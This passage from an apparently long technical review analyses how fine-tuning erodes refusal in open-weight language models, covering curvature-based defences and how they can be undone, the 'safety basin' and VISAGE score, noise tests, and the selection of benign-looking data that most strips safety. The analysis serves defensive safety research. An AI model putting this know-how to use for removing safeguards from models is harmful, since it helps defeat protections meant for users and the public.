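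Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, apply this classical result to slowing harmful fine-tuning of models whose weights anyone can download. Their analysis uses L, an upper limit on the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. If a solution lies at a distance D from the starting weights, ordinary gradient descent is guaranteed to reach a point with a gradient no longer than ε within about L²D²/ε² steps. Nesterov's method, an accelerated form of gradient descent for convex losses, needs about √(2LD²/ε) steps to bring the loss within ε of its minimum. Quadrupling L multiplies the first bound by 16 and the second by 2. Both bounds are for the worst case, and real training can be much faster.

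A developer could also try to increase the distance D, but Rosati and colleagues point out that a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks, and that earlier attempts to increase D did not work. The remaining option is to change the curvature. They conclude that simply flattening the landscape is unlikely to make a model resist training, because it would allow larger learning rates. This seems to contradict the basic argument for flatness.

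Their own method deliberately sharpens the loss. It enlarges the scale of a few weight matrices and compensates elsewhere, so that the model's outputs barely change. This defence uses the rescaling freedom that Dinh and colleagues described. In one test they trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers. The unmodified model passed a harmfulness score of 60% after 40 to 293 steps, depending on the learning rate. When they multiplied the scale by a million, every run at the five learning rates broke down within about ten steps, and the model could no longer predict text properly.

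A smaller multiplier of 1,000 had the opposite effect at the lowest learning rate. Runs ended after 33 steps on average, compared with 293 for the unmodified model, and the average harmfulness score was 67% (at least one of the three runs had broken down). Rosati and colleagues explain that sharpening also makes the gradients larger, which can speed up training with optimisers such as Adam as long as the steps remain stable.

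Another drawback for developers is that the method blocks harmless fine-tuning too. Rosati and colleagues also prove that someone who knows about this kind of slowing can undo it with modest effort. Sharpness of the new loss may therefore prevent accidents, but it won't stop a determined opponent.

The limit of 2/λmax is also less strict in practice than on a parabola. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) describes how training that reaches the limit usually hovers there instead of diverging. It cites earlier work in which the largest usable learning rate reached 40/λmax, 20 times the classical value. One reason is that the gradient seldom points exactly along the sharpest direction. Curvature in that direction is therefore a loose guide to training speed, as it is to forgetting.

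### Two losses, two curvatures

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different losses. The weights can move farther before the behaviour disappears if the behaviour loss is flat, and they take more steps to cover a given distance if the fine-tuning loss is sharp.

Adding a second weight, y, to the earlier one-weight example shows this. Let the behaviour loss be ½κx², as before, and the fine-tuning loss ½(x − 3)² + ½sy². The curvature s doesn't affect the behaviour, but it limits the learning rate to about 1/s. We count the behaviour as lost when the behaviour loss reaches 0.2, which takes the following number of steps.

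| Highest curvature of the fine-tuning loss (s) | Learning rate (1/s) | Steps until loss of the behaviour, flat behaviour loss (κ = 0.1) | Steps until loss of the behaviour, sharp behaviour loss (κ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 11 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 110 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,099 | 69 |

The behaviour lasts longest when its own loss is flat and the fine-tuning loss is sharp. A flat behaviour loss lets the model learn more of the new task before it forgets the behaviour, whereas a sharp fine-tuning loss only slows the learning. With κ = 0.1, the fine-tuning loss has fallen by 89% when the behaviour disappears, whatever the value of s. With κ = 10, it has fallen by only 13%.

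Reversal training is harder to reconcile with the basic argument because the behaviour loss and the fine-tuning loss concern the same outputs. Suppose a model refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−sw)), where w is a weight and s is now a fixed scale. The behaviour loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and the fine-tuning loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of complying. The two losses have the same curvature at every w, and it never exceeds s²/4.

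Two such models, with s = 1 and s = 0.1, both start at sw = 4 and so refuse 98% of the time. For refusal to fall to 50%, w has to drop by 4 in the sharper model and by 40 in the flatter one. But the flatter model allows a learning rate 100 times as high, which makes its steps ten times as long. At these learning rates, both models fall below 50% on the second step. In this simple case, flatness protects refusal only if the person training the model doesn't raise the learning rate to match.

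Kalra and colleagues measured how training on one loss affects another in OLMo-2 7B, a model whose developers released many intermediate versions. They take the update direction from the fine-tuning loss and find the smallest learning rate at which a step in that direction raises a second loss. They call 2 divided by this learning rate the relative critical sharpness. The search takes about five or six evaluations of the loss, which makes it practical for large models.

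Researchers took updates from different mixtures of mathematics and web text like that used in pretraining. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative sharpness of the web-text loss was about ten times that of the other losses they tested. At about 70% web text, the losses had the same relative sharpness, and this mixture allowed the largest step without raising any of them.

They then trained the model on a billion tokens of various mixtures. About 60% web text, close to the predicted share, gave the best compromise between GSM8K and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Scores on GSM8K, which tested the new task, were generally highest when the learning rate took the model out of the pretraining basin, while MMLU scores held up best when the model stayed inside it.

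Relative critical sharpness depends on the slope of the other loss as well as its curvature. In the quadratic approximation it equals uᵀHu/uᵀg, where u is the update direction and g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the other loss. It can be high because the other loss curves steeply along the update, or because the update initially hardly lowers that loss. Either could explain the high value for mathematics.

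### How a path can bend towards refusal

Fine-tuning on an unrelated task would do little harm to refusal if it moved the weights in a random direction, because they would barely move along the few directions to which refusal is sensitive. Springer and colleagues propose that training can start in a harmless direction and then turn toward the sensitive ones. They state three requirements, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition.

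Let F be the Fisher matrix for a skill such as refusal, measured at the starting weights. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss there, and let P be the projection onto the d sharpest directions of F, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in those directions and discards the rest. The requirements are:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the remaining ones add up to no more than a small number ε.
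2. **Initial orthogonality.** The fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The fine-tuning gradient turns towards the sensitive directions as the weights move: ‖F^(1/2)P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ.

Here ∇g is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. Multiplying it by g gives the acceleration of the weights under gradient flow, so the third requirement concerns how the path bends. The factor F^(1/2) gives more weight to acceleration in sharper directions.

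Two weights are enough to see the effect. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x + cxy and the behaviour loss ½λy², with both weights starting at 0. The behaviour depends only on y, and the slope of the fine-tuning loss in y is cx, which is zero at the start. Under gradient flow the weights follow

dx/dt = 1 − cy and dy/dt = −cx

At first y is tiny, so x grows at a rate of about 1 and x ≈ t. Putting this into the second equation gives dy/dt ≈ −ct, and therefore

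y ≈ −ct²/2

The behaviour loss is then

½λy² ≈ λc²t⁴/8

With λ = 100 and c = 0.2, this is 0.5t⁴, or about 0.03 at t = 0.5, 0.5 at t = 1 and 8 at t = 2. (The exact solution, y = (1 − cosh ct)/c, gives 8.2 at t = 2.) y moves only because c, the off-diagonal entry of the fine-tuning Hessian, is nonzero.

Springer and colleagues suggest that this fourth-power growth explains why safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly. Each doubling of the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so a long period of little damage can precede a rapid failure. At the very start, however, a fourth power grows more slowly than a square. If the path were straight instead of bending, and the gradient had a small constant component of 0.05 in the sensitive direction, then y = −0.05t and the behaviour loss would be 0.125t².

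| Time (t) | Behaviour loss on the bending path | Behaviour loss on the straight path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.00125 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.5 |

Early in fine-tuning, even a slight direct overlap does more damage than a bend in the path. Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which refusal dropped sharply within five gradient steps. Direct overlap explains such an early drop more easily than a bend in the path does.

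### What the theorem establishes

The general result combines two theorems. In the first, the drift into the sensitive directions, weighted by F^(1/2), is at least about γt²/2. In the second, the loss of the skill is at least about half the square of this weighted drift. The loss of the skill is therefore at least about γ²t⁴/8.

In the paper's corollary, the loss instead grows in proportion to λγ²t⁴. The extra λ is a mistake, because γ already includes the curvature through F^(1/2). The proof in the appendix ends with γ²t⁴, without the extra λ. In the two-weight example, γ = c√λ = 2, so γ²t⁴/8 is 0.5t⁴, which agrees with the direct calculation. Doubling λ doubles the loss in that calculation, but would quadruple it under the corollary. The extra λ is correct in the informal version in the paper's introduction, where γ doesn't include the F^(1/2) weighting.

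The error terms are a more serious problem. The bound on the drift subtracts a term proportional to εt, which is larger than γt²/2 when t is very small, unless ε is zero. The bound on the loss subtracts a term that can be as large as t³, which outweighs t⁴ for small t. But the Taylor expansion behind both theorems requires t to be small. There may therefore be no range of t in which the bounds guarantee any damage.

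A small change to the two-weight example shows that the gap is real. The fine-tuning loss stays the same, but the behaviour loss becomes ½λ(y + ½cx²)². At the starting point it has the same Hessian as before, and all three requirements hold with the same γ, but its valley now curves along y = −½cx². The fine-tuning path follows almost the same curve, so it stays near the valley floor. At t = 2 the behaviour loss is about 0.01, compared with 8.2 for the straight valley. If the valley curved the opposite way, with y − ½cx² in the formula, the behaviour loss would be about four times as large as for the straight valley.

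The Alignment Instability Condition therefore does not guarantee damage, even for an idealised model, because the outcome also depends on how the sensitive directions change along the path. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues also require the coupling to be stronger than the rotation of the sensitive directions, and the curved valley does not meet this requirement. They argue that the sensitive directions of real models change during fine-tuning too, but did not track this in their experiments.

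The valley's curvature also affects defences that remove the sensitive component from every update. Such a defence keeps both y and the behaviour loss at 0 in the straight valley, despite the coupling, but in the curved valley, holding y at 0 produces a behaviour loss of λc²t⁴/8. The defence therefore needs to track the sensitive directions as training proceeds, which Springer and colleagues also recommend.

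### Are the requirements true of real models?

Springer and colleagues tested the low-rank requirement on safe answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers labelled for safety. They estimated the Fisher matrix separately for each weight matrix, using 100 answers and a random projection to 4,096 dimensions to keep the calculation manageable. The eigenvalues fell steeply in every type of weight matrix. An estimate from 100 answers can't have more than 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so only the decline within those 100 is evidence of concentration.

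*Safety at One Shot* (2026) offers similar evidence from the gradients that restore refusal in models that have lost it. These gradients lie in a low-rank subspace in several models, and the gradient from a single refusal example is close to the average over a batch. Different safety examples therefore push the weights in much the same direction.

These directions may not be specific to safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for safety-specific directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They took the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights. They then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of each weight change that lay in those directions.

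This part improved mathematical ability more than an equally large part in random directions did. It also made the models trained on harmful answers more harmful. Weight changes in these directions seem to have large effects of any kind. Removing these directions from a mixed training run lowered both harmfulness and mathematical ability.

Both kinds of weight change had about as much of their squared length in these directions as in random subspaces of the same size. Even a small, chance-level overlap can be enough to do damage when the directions are very sharp. Ponkshe and colleagues studied the main directions of weight changes rather than those of the Fisher matrix, so their result doesn't directly contradict the low-rank requirement. But it makes it less likely that developers could protect refusal by blocking changes along a few directions without also hampering useful learning.

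Nobody has yet shown that the third requirement holds in a language model. Springer and colleagues did not measure the coupling and call the calculation computationally prohibitive. A rough estimate may be possible, because (∇g)g is approximately the difference between the gradients at two nearby points on the path, divided by the time between them. This estimate would test the part of the theory that distinguishes it from the ordinary quadratic formula, though noise in the gradients could make the estimate unreliable.

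### The experiments with an overlap score

Springer and colleagues measured an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, calculated from the actual weight changes after fine-tuning and the projected Fisher matrices. This is the quadratic formula for forgetting without the factor of ½. They wanted to see whether they could use the score to identify which datasets damage safety.

The researchers fine-tuned the small chat models Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The three benign datasets were dialogue summaries (SamSum), 100 random examples from Alpaca and 100 from GSM8K. Three others looked harmless, or at least not openly harmful, but had been chosen because training on them can make models harmful: 100 Alpaca examples with gradients similar to those of harmful data, risky financial advice and bad medical advice. The seventh contained 100 harmful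 requests with compliant answers. After training, each model answered 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Fine-tuning data | Full fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B | Full fine-tuning, LLaMA-3.2-3B | LoRA, Qwen3-1.7B | LoRA, LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
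| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, random | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests and answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but in its results LLaMA scored 1.10 after LoRA training on either SamSum or GSM8K, no worse than before. The same data also affected the two models very differently. Full fine-tuning on a hundred maths problems raised Qwen's score to 3.42, not far below the 3.98 it reached with openly harmful data, but raised LLaMA's only to 1.38.

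Under full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated the harmful dataset and the two sets of bad advice from the three benign datasets. However, the selected Alpaca examples scored like benign data, although they made both models about as harmful as the bad advice did. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of the Alpaca examples could explain this. Under LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues propose that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, or that coupling matters more under LoRA, but they tested neither idea.

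These results give some support to the quadratic formula and very little to the bending mechanism. The overlap score depends on where the weights ended up, so it can't distinguish a path that bent towards the sensitive directions from one that headed there from the start. It also grows with the square of the distance moved, so a dataset can score higher just by moving the weights farther. Calculating the score requires the weight changes that fine-tuning produces, so a developer can't do it from the dataset alone, although the paper implies otherwise. A developer could still use the score as a check after training, before testing the model's answers.

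### Direct overlap or a bending path?

Several experiments suggest that direct overlap causes much of the damage in practice. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts work from 2024 in which researchers selected 100 benign examples whose gradients pointed towards those of harmful examples and away from those of safe ones. After training on these, a model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. This difference suggests that the initial gradient matters.

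In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of three chat models on harmful answers and took the resulting weight changes as "danger" directions. They then trained the original models with LoRA on 5,000 benign examples from Alpaca or Dolly, another public instruction collection, and recorded how far the weights had moved in the danger directions at each step.

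When Qwen3-8B was trained on Dolly, its weights moved quickly in the danger directions at first and more slowly later. A safety score based on a separate grading model fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0 during the fast phase, then dropped below 1.0 as the movement slowed. Most other combinations of model and dataset showed a similar gentle decline followed by a collapse, though Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell more evenly on Alpaca.

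The late collapse fits the fourth-power law, but the weights' movement doesn't. On a bending path, the weights should drift slowly at first and then accelerate, roughly as t². Instead, they moved quickly at first and then slowed. This looks more like direct overlap combined with a basin that has a fairly flat floor and steep sides, which is how Wang and colleagues interpret it. However, their danger directions are differences between trained models, not the sharpest directions of the Fisher matrix, so they could have missed a slow drift of the kind Springer and colleagues describe.

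Wang and colleagues also scored individual training examples by how far a single gradient step on each would move the weights in a danger direction and away from a safe one. Qwen3-8B complied with 71% of harmful requests after training on the 1,000 Dolly examples in the highest-scoring group, and with under 3% after training on the lowest-scoring group. The gradient-matching method from 2024 did much worse on this model and dataset, where its highest-scoring group led to less harmful compliance than its lowest.

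The new scores worked best when computed at weights where safety was already sensitive to small changes, including weights from partway through a fine-tuning run. When the scores were computed at less sensitive weights, compliance after training on the highest-scoring group was 38% instead of 71%. A gradient measured at one point on the path therefore does not fully predict what happens later, even if direct overlap explains much of the damage.

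The kind of path also determines how much longer a behaviour lasts when its loss is flatter. Suppose again that the model loses the behaviour when the behaviour loss reaches 0.2. On the straight path with an overlap of 0.05, lowering λ from 100 to 1 postpones this from t = 1.3 to t = 12.6, a factor of ten. On the bending path, the same change postpones it only from about t = 0.8 to t = 2.5, a factor of about three. Lowering c from 0.2 to 0.05 would double the time on the bending path. In this example c is also the largest curvature of the fine-tuning loss, so the curvature that limits the learning rate also moves the weights towards the behaviour's sensitive direction.

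## Noise tests on released language models

Springer and colleagues could not measure the bending of the path because it took too much computation, and most other quantities in the theory are also hard to obtain for a model with billions of weights. A noise test is much easier and needs no gradients or fine-tuning. The researcher adds a random number to each weight, runs a benchmark on the altered model, and repeats this with larger and larger noise. A plot of the score against the size of the noise shows how far the weights can move in a random direction before a behaviour disappears.

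### The safety basin and its score

Peng, Chen and colleagues introduced the term "safety basin" in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) after testing four chat models with seven or eight billion weights: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. At each noise level, the model responded to 80 harmful requests from AdvBench. A program searched the responses for stock refusal phrases and counted any response without one as a successful attack.

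All four models kept refusing until the noise reached a certain level, beyond which the attack success rate jumped almost like a step function. The noisy models that complied still wrote fluent text, so the jump was not simply a collapse into gibberish. Peng and colleagues also found a basin in Llama-2 when they replaced the phrase search with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, and when they used a different set of harmful requests. However, the phrase search sometimes miscounted answers from Llama-2's base model, which has had no refusal training, as refusals because they repeated the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation).

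Peng and colleagues scaled the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, so a noise level of 0.1 means a 10% change in every layer. This answers the simplest form of the rescaling objection, because in the earlier network with weights a and b, changing each weight by 10% has the same effect on the product at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). But fine-tuning doesn't scale its steps this way, so two networks that tolerate the same relative noise can still lose a behaviour at different speeds, as the networks at (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) did under plain gradient descent.

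To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate in %)

The average covers noise levels from −0.5 to 0.5 but includes only noisy copies with an attack success rate below 100%. Results are averaged over three random directions, which gave a mean close to that from eight.

VISAGE leaves out the copies that never refuse, so it measures the basin's depth but captures its width poorly. Suppose one model refuses everything up to a noise level of 0.4 and nothing beyond, and another does the same with a cutoff of 0.1. Read literally, the formula gives both models 100. If the average included every noisy copy, they would score 80 and 20. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work.

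The score also depends on the system prompt. With the same weights, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 scored 74.1 with its default prompt and 20.8 with no system prompt. When Peng and colleagues removed the system prompt from Vicuna-7B-v1.3, some noisy copies refused more often than the original. Without the prompt, the original weights were therefore not at a minimum of the behaviour loss, although the basic argument for flatness requires them to be.

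Peng and colleagues say that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning before anyone has fine-tuned the model. They tested this on two models, training both on harmful examples.

| Model | VISAGE | Attack success before training | After 10 harmful examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

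The model with the higher score did slightly better each time, but ten examples were enough to remove most of the refusals from both. With only two models, a score that had nothing to do with durability would put them in the right order half the time. (Elsewhere the paper gives the same Vicuna model a score of 77.4.)

When Peng and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples into the 100 harmful ones, both models kept refusing. The researchers attribute this to the weights staying inside the basin. But adding safe examples is a form of replay, which can preserve refusal even in a narrow basin.

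A plot of the weights after each pass through the harmful data shows them leaving the basin. Any training that stops a model from refusing must move its weights out of the region where it refuses, so the plot illustrates the loss of refusal but doesn't explain it.

### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues tested more behaviours and more kinds of direction. They first released their paper in May 2025 as *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, and a revised version appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They used the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an eight-billion-weight Mistral model. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, mathematics with GSM8K, programming with HumanEval and safety with AdvBench. They added noise with the same standard deviation σ to every weight.

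As the weights moved in a random direction, the scores stayed nearly constant at first and then fell steeply. Different random directions gave almost identical curves, so Chen and colleagues call this the "most-case" landscape. In Llama and Qwen, safety scores fell at about the same noise level as general knowledge scores, while programming scores fell at a lower level. In the Mistral model, safety scores fell at a much lower noise level than general knowledge scores. Chen and colleagues infer that Mistral may lose its refusals more easily in fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning directions they examined were all from Qwen.

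Larger models tolerated more noise. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, the largest had the widest basins, nearly twice as wide as those of the 7-billion-weight model. Peng and colleagues had also found a wider safety basin in a larger model.

The published version adds a statistical statement: with 99% confidence, more than 90% of random directions form a basin at σ = 0.01. Testing 44 random directions is enough to support this if all of them form a basin. The value 0.01 may be a mistake, since it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which puts the safety basin of Qwen2.5-7B at σ = 0.003 and shows programming scores falling to zero by 0.006. The statement also covers only random directions, and fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in a random direction.

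Chen and colleagues also used gradients to search for the direction that damages a model most. Along this worst-case direction, every benchmark score had already collapsed at the smallest step in their plots.

Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took three models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B or a closely related model and measured scores along the line from the original weights through each one.

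- **Qwen2.5-7B-1M** is the developer's own version for very long texts. Along the line to this model, the curves resembled those for random noise.
- **One pass through Alpaca** gave a narrower basin with steeper sides.
- **Ten training steps on harmful AdvBench data** gave a direction in which all the scores fell quickly, until the model answered only with phrases such as "Sure, here is".

Chen and colleagues use "benign" only for the first case and call Alpaca training "normal", but Alpaca is benign in the sense used here. Their result therefore suggests that the displacement from benign fine-tuning can do more damage than random noise of the same length. This displacement also differs between datasets, which a random-noise test can't detect.

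### Why the basin has a flat floor

The flat floor in these plots comes partly from how benchmarks score answers. Chen and colleagues found a plateau with right-or-wrong scores but a smooth curve with likelihoods. They use this to explain a disagreement with Peng and colleagues, who found that scores on three MMLU subjects peaked at the original weights and declined gradually with noise. The explanation is incomplete because Peng and colleagues plotted MMLU accuracy, which counts each answer as right or wrong even if likelihoods decide which answer the model picks.

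A calculation shows how a smooth loss can produce both a plateau and a cliff. Suppose a model must write a 100-token answer. At each token it gives the right choice a probability of 95% and a single rival 5%, so the log-odds in favour of the right choice are about 3. The model always picks the likelier token, and the answer counts as correct only if all 100 tokens are right. Noise in the weights adds a random amount with standard deviation s to the log-odds, independently for each token.

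| Noise in the log-odds (s) | Average loss per token (nats) | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.063 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 0.075 | 87% |
| 1.5 | 0.12 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.1% |

The loss rises from the start, and by s = 0.75 it has grown by more than a quarter while the score has hardly changed. This is only a sketch, because real tokens have different margins and their errors are not independent. By the same reasoning, a model can lose much of its safety margin and still refuse every request in the test. Measuring the probability of refusal as well as the number of refusals would reveal the smaller margin.

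### A guarantee for every direction

Chen and colleagues also use how well a model tolerates noise to derive a limit on how much damage any fine-tuning can do, even in the worst direction. They use randomised smoothing, which replaces the model's own score with p, the average score of many copies of the model, each with fresh noise of standard deviation σ.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the weights w. Fine-tuning shifts the centre of the cloud by Δ. If Δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so their average scores can't differ much, however jagged the landscape is.

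The worst landscape for a given p has a flat wall perpendicular to Δ, with a score of 1 on the near side and 0 beyond. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For a share p of the cloud to lie on the near side, the wall must stand at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from w. Moving the centre towards the wall by ‖Δ‖ shortens this distance by ‖Δ‖. For any score between 0 and 1, and any direction of movement, it follows that

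average score after fine-tuning ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ)

If p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003 for the safety of Qwen2.5-7B, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, and the guaranteed score falls to one half at a displacement of about 0.0038 from the original weights. The guaranteed score is 0.83 at a displacement of 0.001 and 0.02 at 0.01.

Adding random noise with σ = 0.003 to each of the model's 7.6 billion weights moves the weight vector a distance of about 260, nearly 70,000 times the distance at which the guaranteed score falls to one half. The two distances are compatible because the noise is spread over billions of directions and moves the weights by only about 0.003 along any one of them. The noise therefore tests each direction only to about that distance, and a guarantee derived from the test can't cover distances much larger than that.

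Real fine-tuning moves the weights much farther than 0.0038. A single Adam step with a learning rate of 0.00002 can move 7.6 billion weights a Euclidean distance of about 1.7. Chen and colleagues measured several weight displacements from Qwen2.5-7B, but the figures for their own fine-tuning runs differ greatly between the paper's two versions.

| Distance from Qwen2.5-7B to | First version (2025) | Published version (2026) |
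|---|---|---|
| Models trained on AdvBench | 26.9 | 0.071 |
| Models trained on Alpaca | 37.9 and 100.9 | 0.25 to 3.14 |
| Its own base model | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 | 152 |

The guarantee covers none of these models. Even for the shortest displacement, 0.071, guaranteeing a score of at least one half would require a model that scores 0.9 under noise of σ = 0.055, about 18 times the noise in the test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that common fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region, but they argue that the guarantee is a lower limit and that ordinary fine-tuning does not follow the worst direction.

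Chen and colleagues also say that all these models lie inside the basin, because each distance is below 251, the typical length of noise at σ = 0.003 across seven billion weights. This doesn't follow, because a distance measured with random noise applies only to random directions. The base model is only 26 away, yet they left base models out of their tests because these models can't hold a conversation and so can't be scored on any of the benchmarks. By this measure, the AdvBench run is also inside the basin, although it used data chosen to destroy refusal.

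Another limitation is that the guarantee covers the average over noisy copies, not the fine-tuned model itself. It only helps if whoever runs the model adds fresh noise to the weights, and someone who downloads a model to strip out its refusals has no reason to do that. Chen and colleagues derive a further result for a single noisy copy, but it assumes a limit on how steeply the benchmark score can change with the weights, which right-or-wrong scores don't have because they jump between values.

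A larger σ would extend the guarantee proportionally, and Chen and colleagues also tried to widen the basin by adding noise during training. Covering the Alpaca run of length 37.9 in the first version would require a σ of about 30, thousands of times the noise the model now tolerates.

### Wide in one direction, narrow in another

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the safety basin of Llama-2-7B in two kinds of direction. The alignment direction is the difference between the chat model's weights and the base model's. A harmful direction is the weight change from fine-tuning the model on harmful examples (they used between 10 and 500). Refusal survived large movements along the alignment direction but only small ones along a harmful direction. They call this shape a "narrow safety basin".

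The lopsided shape fits the theory, in which a few directions have most of the curvature. Yang and colleagues go further and treat everything perpendicular to the alignment direction as potentially harmful, citing a cosine of only about 0.0006 between the harmful and alignment directions (0 means exactly perpendicular). But random directions were also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.008, and chat models tolerate a good deal of random noise. Being perpendicular to the alignment direction therefore can't be what makes a harmful direction dangerous. A more likely reason is that training on harmful answers selects directions that change refusal quickly.

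Moving the chat model far enough backwards along the alignment direction also makes it less safe, because subtracting the full difference between the chat and base models gives the base model. Peng and colleagues followed this line in Llama-2-7B and found a flat region around the chat model but a much higher attack success rate at the base model.

Yang and colleagues turned their finding into a training method, also called AsFT, which adds a penalty on the part of the weight change that is perpendicular to the alignment direction:

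total loss = task loss + λ‖Δ⊥‖²

Here Δ⊥ is the perpendicular part and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At a cosine of 0.0006, more than 99.9999% of a displacement's squared length comes from the perpendicular part, so the penalty is almost the same as penalizing the total distance moved.

Yang and colleagues tested AsFT by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 examples, of which 0% to 20% were harmful. On average, the model gave unsafe answers to 21.5% of malicious instructions after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.1% after AsFT, with about the same accuracy on the new task. The better variant of Lisa, an earlier method that also limits how far the weights drift, reached 14.5%. This suggests that AsFT has some advantage over Lisa, but the two methods differ in more than the direction of the penalty. Comparing AsFT with a plain distance penalty of the same strength would better test whether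 the alignment direction matters.

Most of the improvement came from the runs with harmful examples. On clean data, AsFT lowered the rate only from 2.4% to 1.6%. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use such a penalty to guard against harmful examples hidden in the customers' data, but the penalty offers no protection once someone has the weights and can train without it.

### From noise to fine-tuning

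Noise tests apply most directly to changes that resemble noise, such as rounding the weights to save memory. They would also be useful for benign fine-tuning if models that tolerate more noise kept more of their refusals, but results for Llama-3.1-8B give reason not to assume this. Chen and colleagues found that the model's safety withstood about as much noise as its general knowledge did, yet Cao and colleagues found that it lost many of its refusals after brief training on ordinary instructions.

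Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measuring VISAGE with 100 random directions before and after benign fine-tuning on the Dolly instructions. Each run used 3,000 examples, chosen at random or by the length of the gradient each produced in the original model.

| Model and examples | VISAGE | Attack success rate |
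|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before fine-tuning | 78.5 | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, longest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, near-median gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before fine-tuning | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, longest gradients | 48.9 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, near-median gradients | 59.3 | 4.9% |

Qwen began with the higher VISAGE score but had the higher attack success rate after all three kinds of fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues found the opposite pattern with Llama-2 and Vicuna. The comparison is imperfect because Bach and colleagues set the range of noise separately for each model. But opposite results from two pairs of models don't support using VISAGE to predict what fine-tuning will do. A proper test would need many models, the same noise scale for all of them, and fine-tuning that continues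 until each has learned the new task equally well.

A poor result in a noise test is more informative about reversal training than a good one. A noise test reflects the average curvature, whereas reversal training tends to follow the sharpest directions. The sharpest direction is at least as sharp as the average, so a behaviour that disappears under slight noise must also be easy to destroy in at least one direction. A behaviour that withstands heavy noise may still be just as easy to destroy along a sharp direction.

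The Dolly results also suggest that benign fine-tuning changes the basin itself. With randomly chosen examples, Qwen's attack success rate rose by 10.6 percentage points and its VISAGE score fell by 21.5, while Llama's rate rose by 6.6 points and its score fell by 14.9. Fine-tuning therefore reduced safety more, on average, in noisy copies of the models than in the models themselves, so an ordinary safety test right after benign fine-tuning may understate how fragile refusal has become.

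## Curvature of refusal before and after benign fine-tuning

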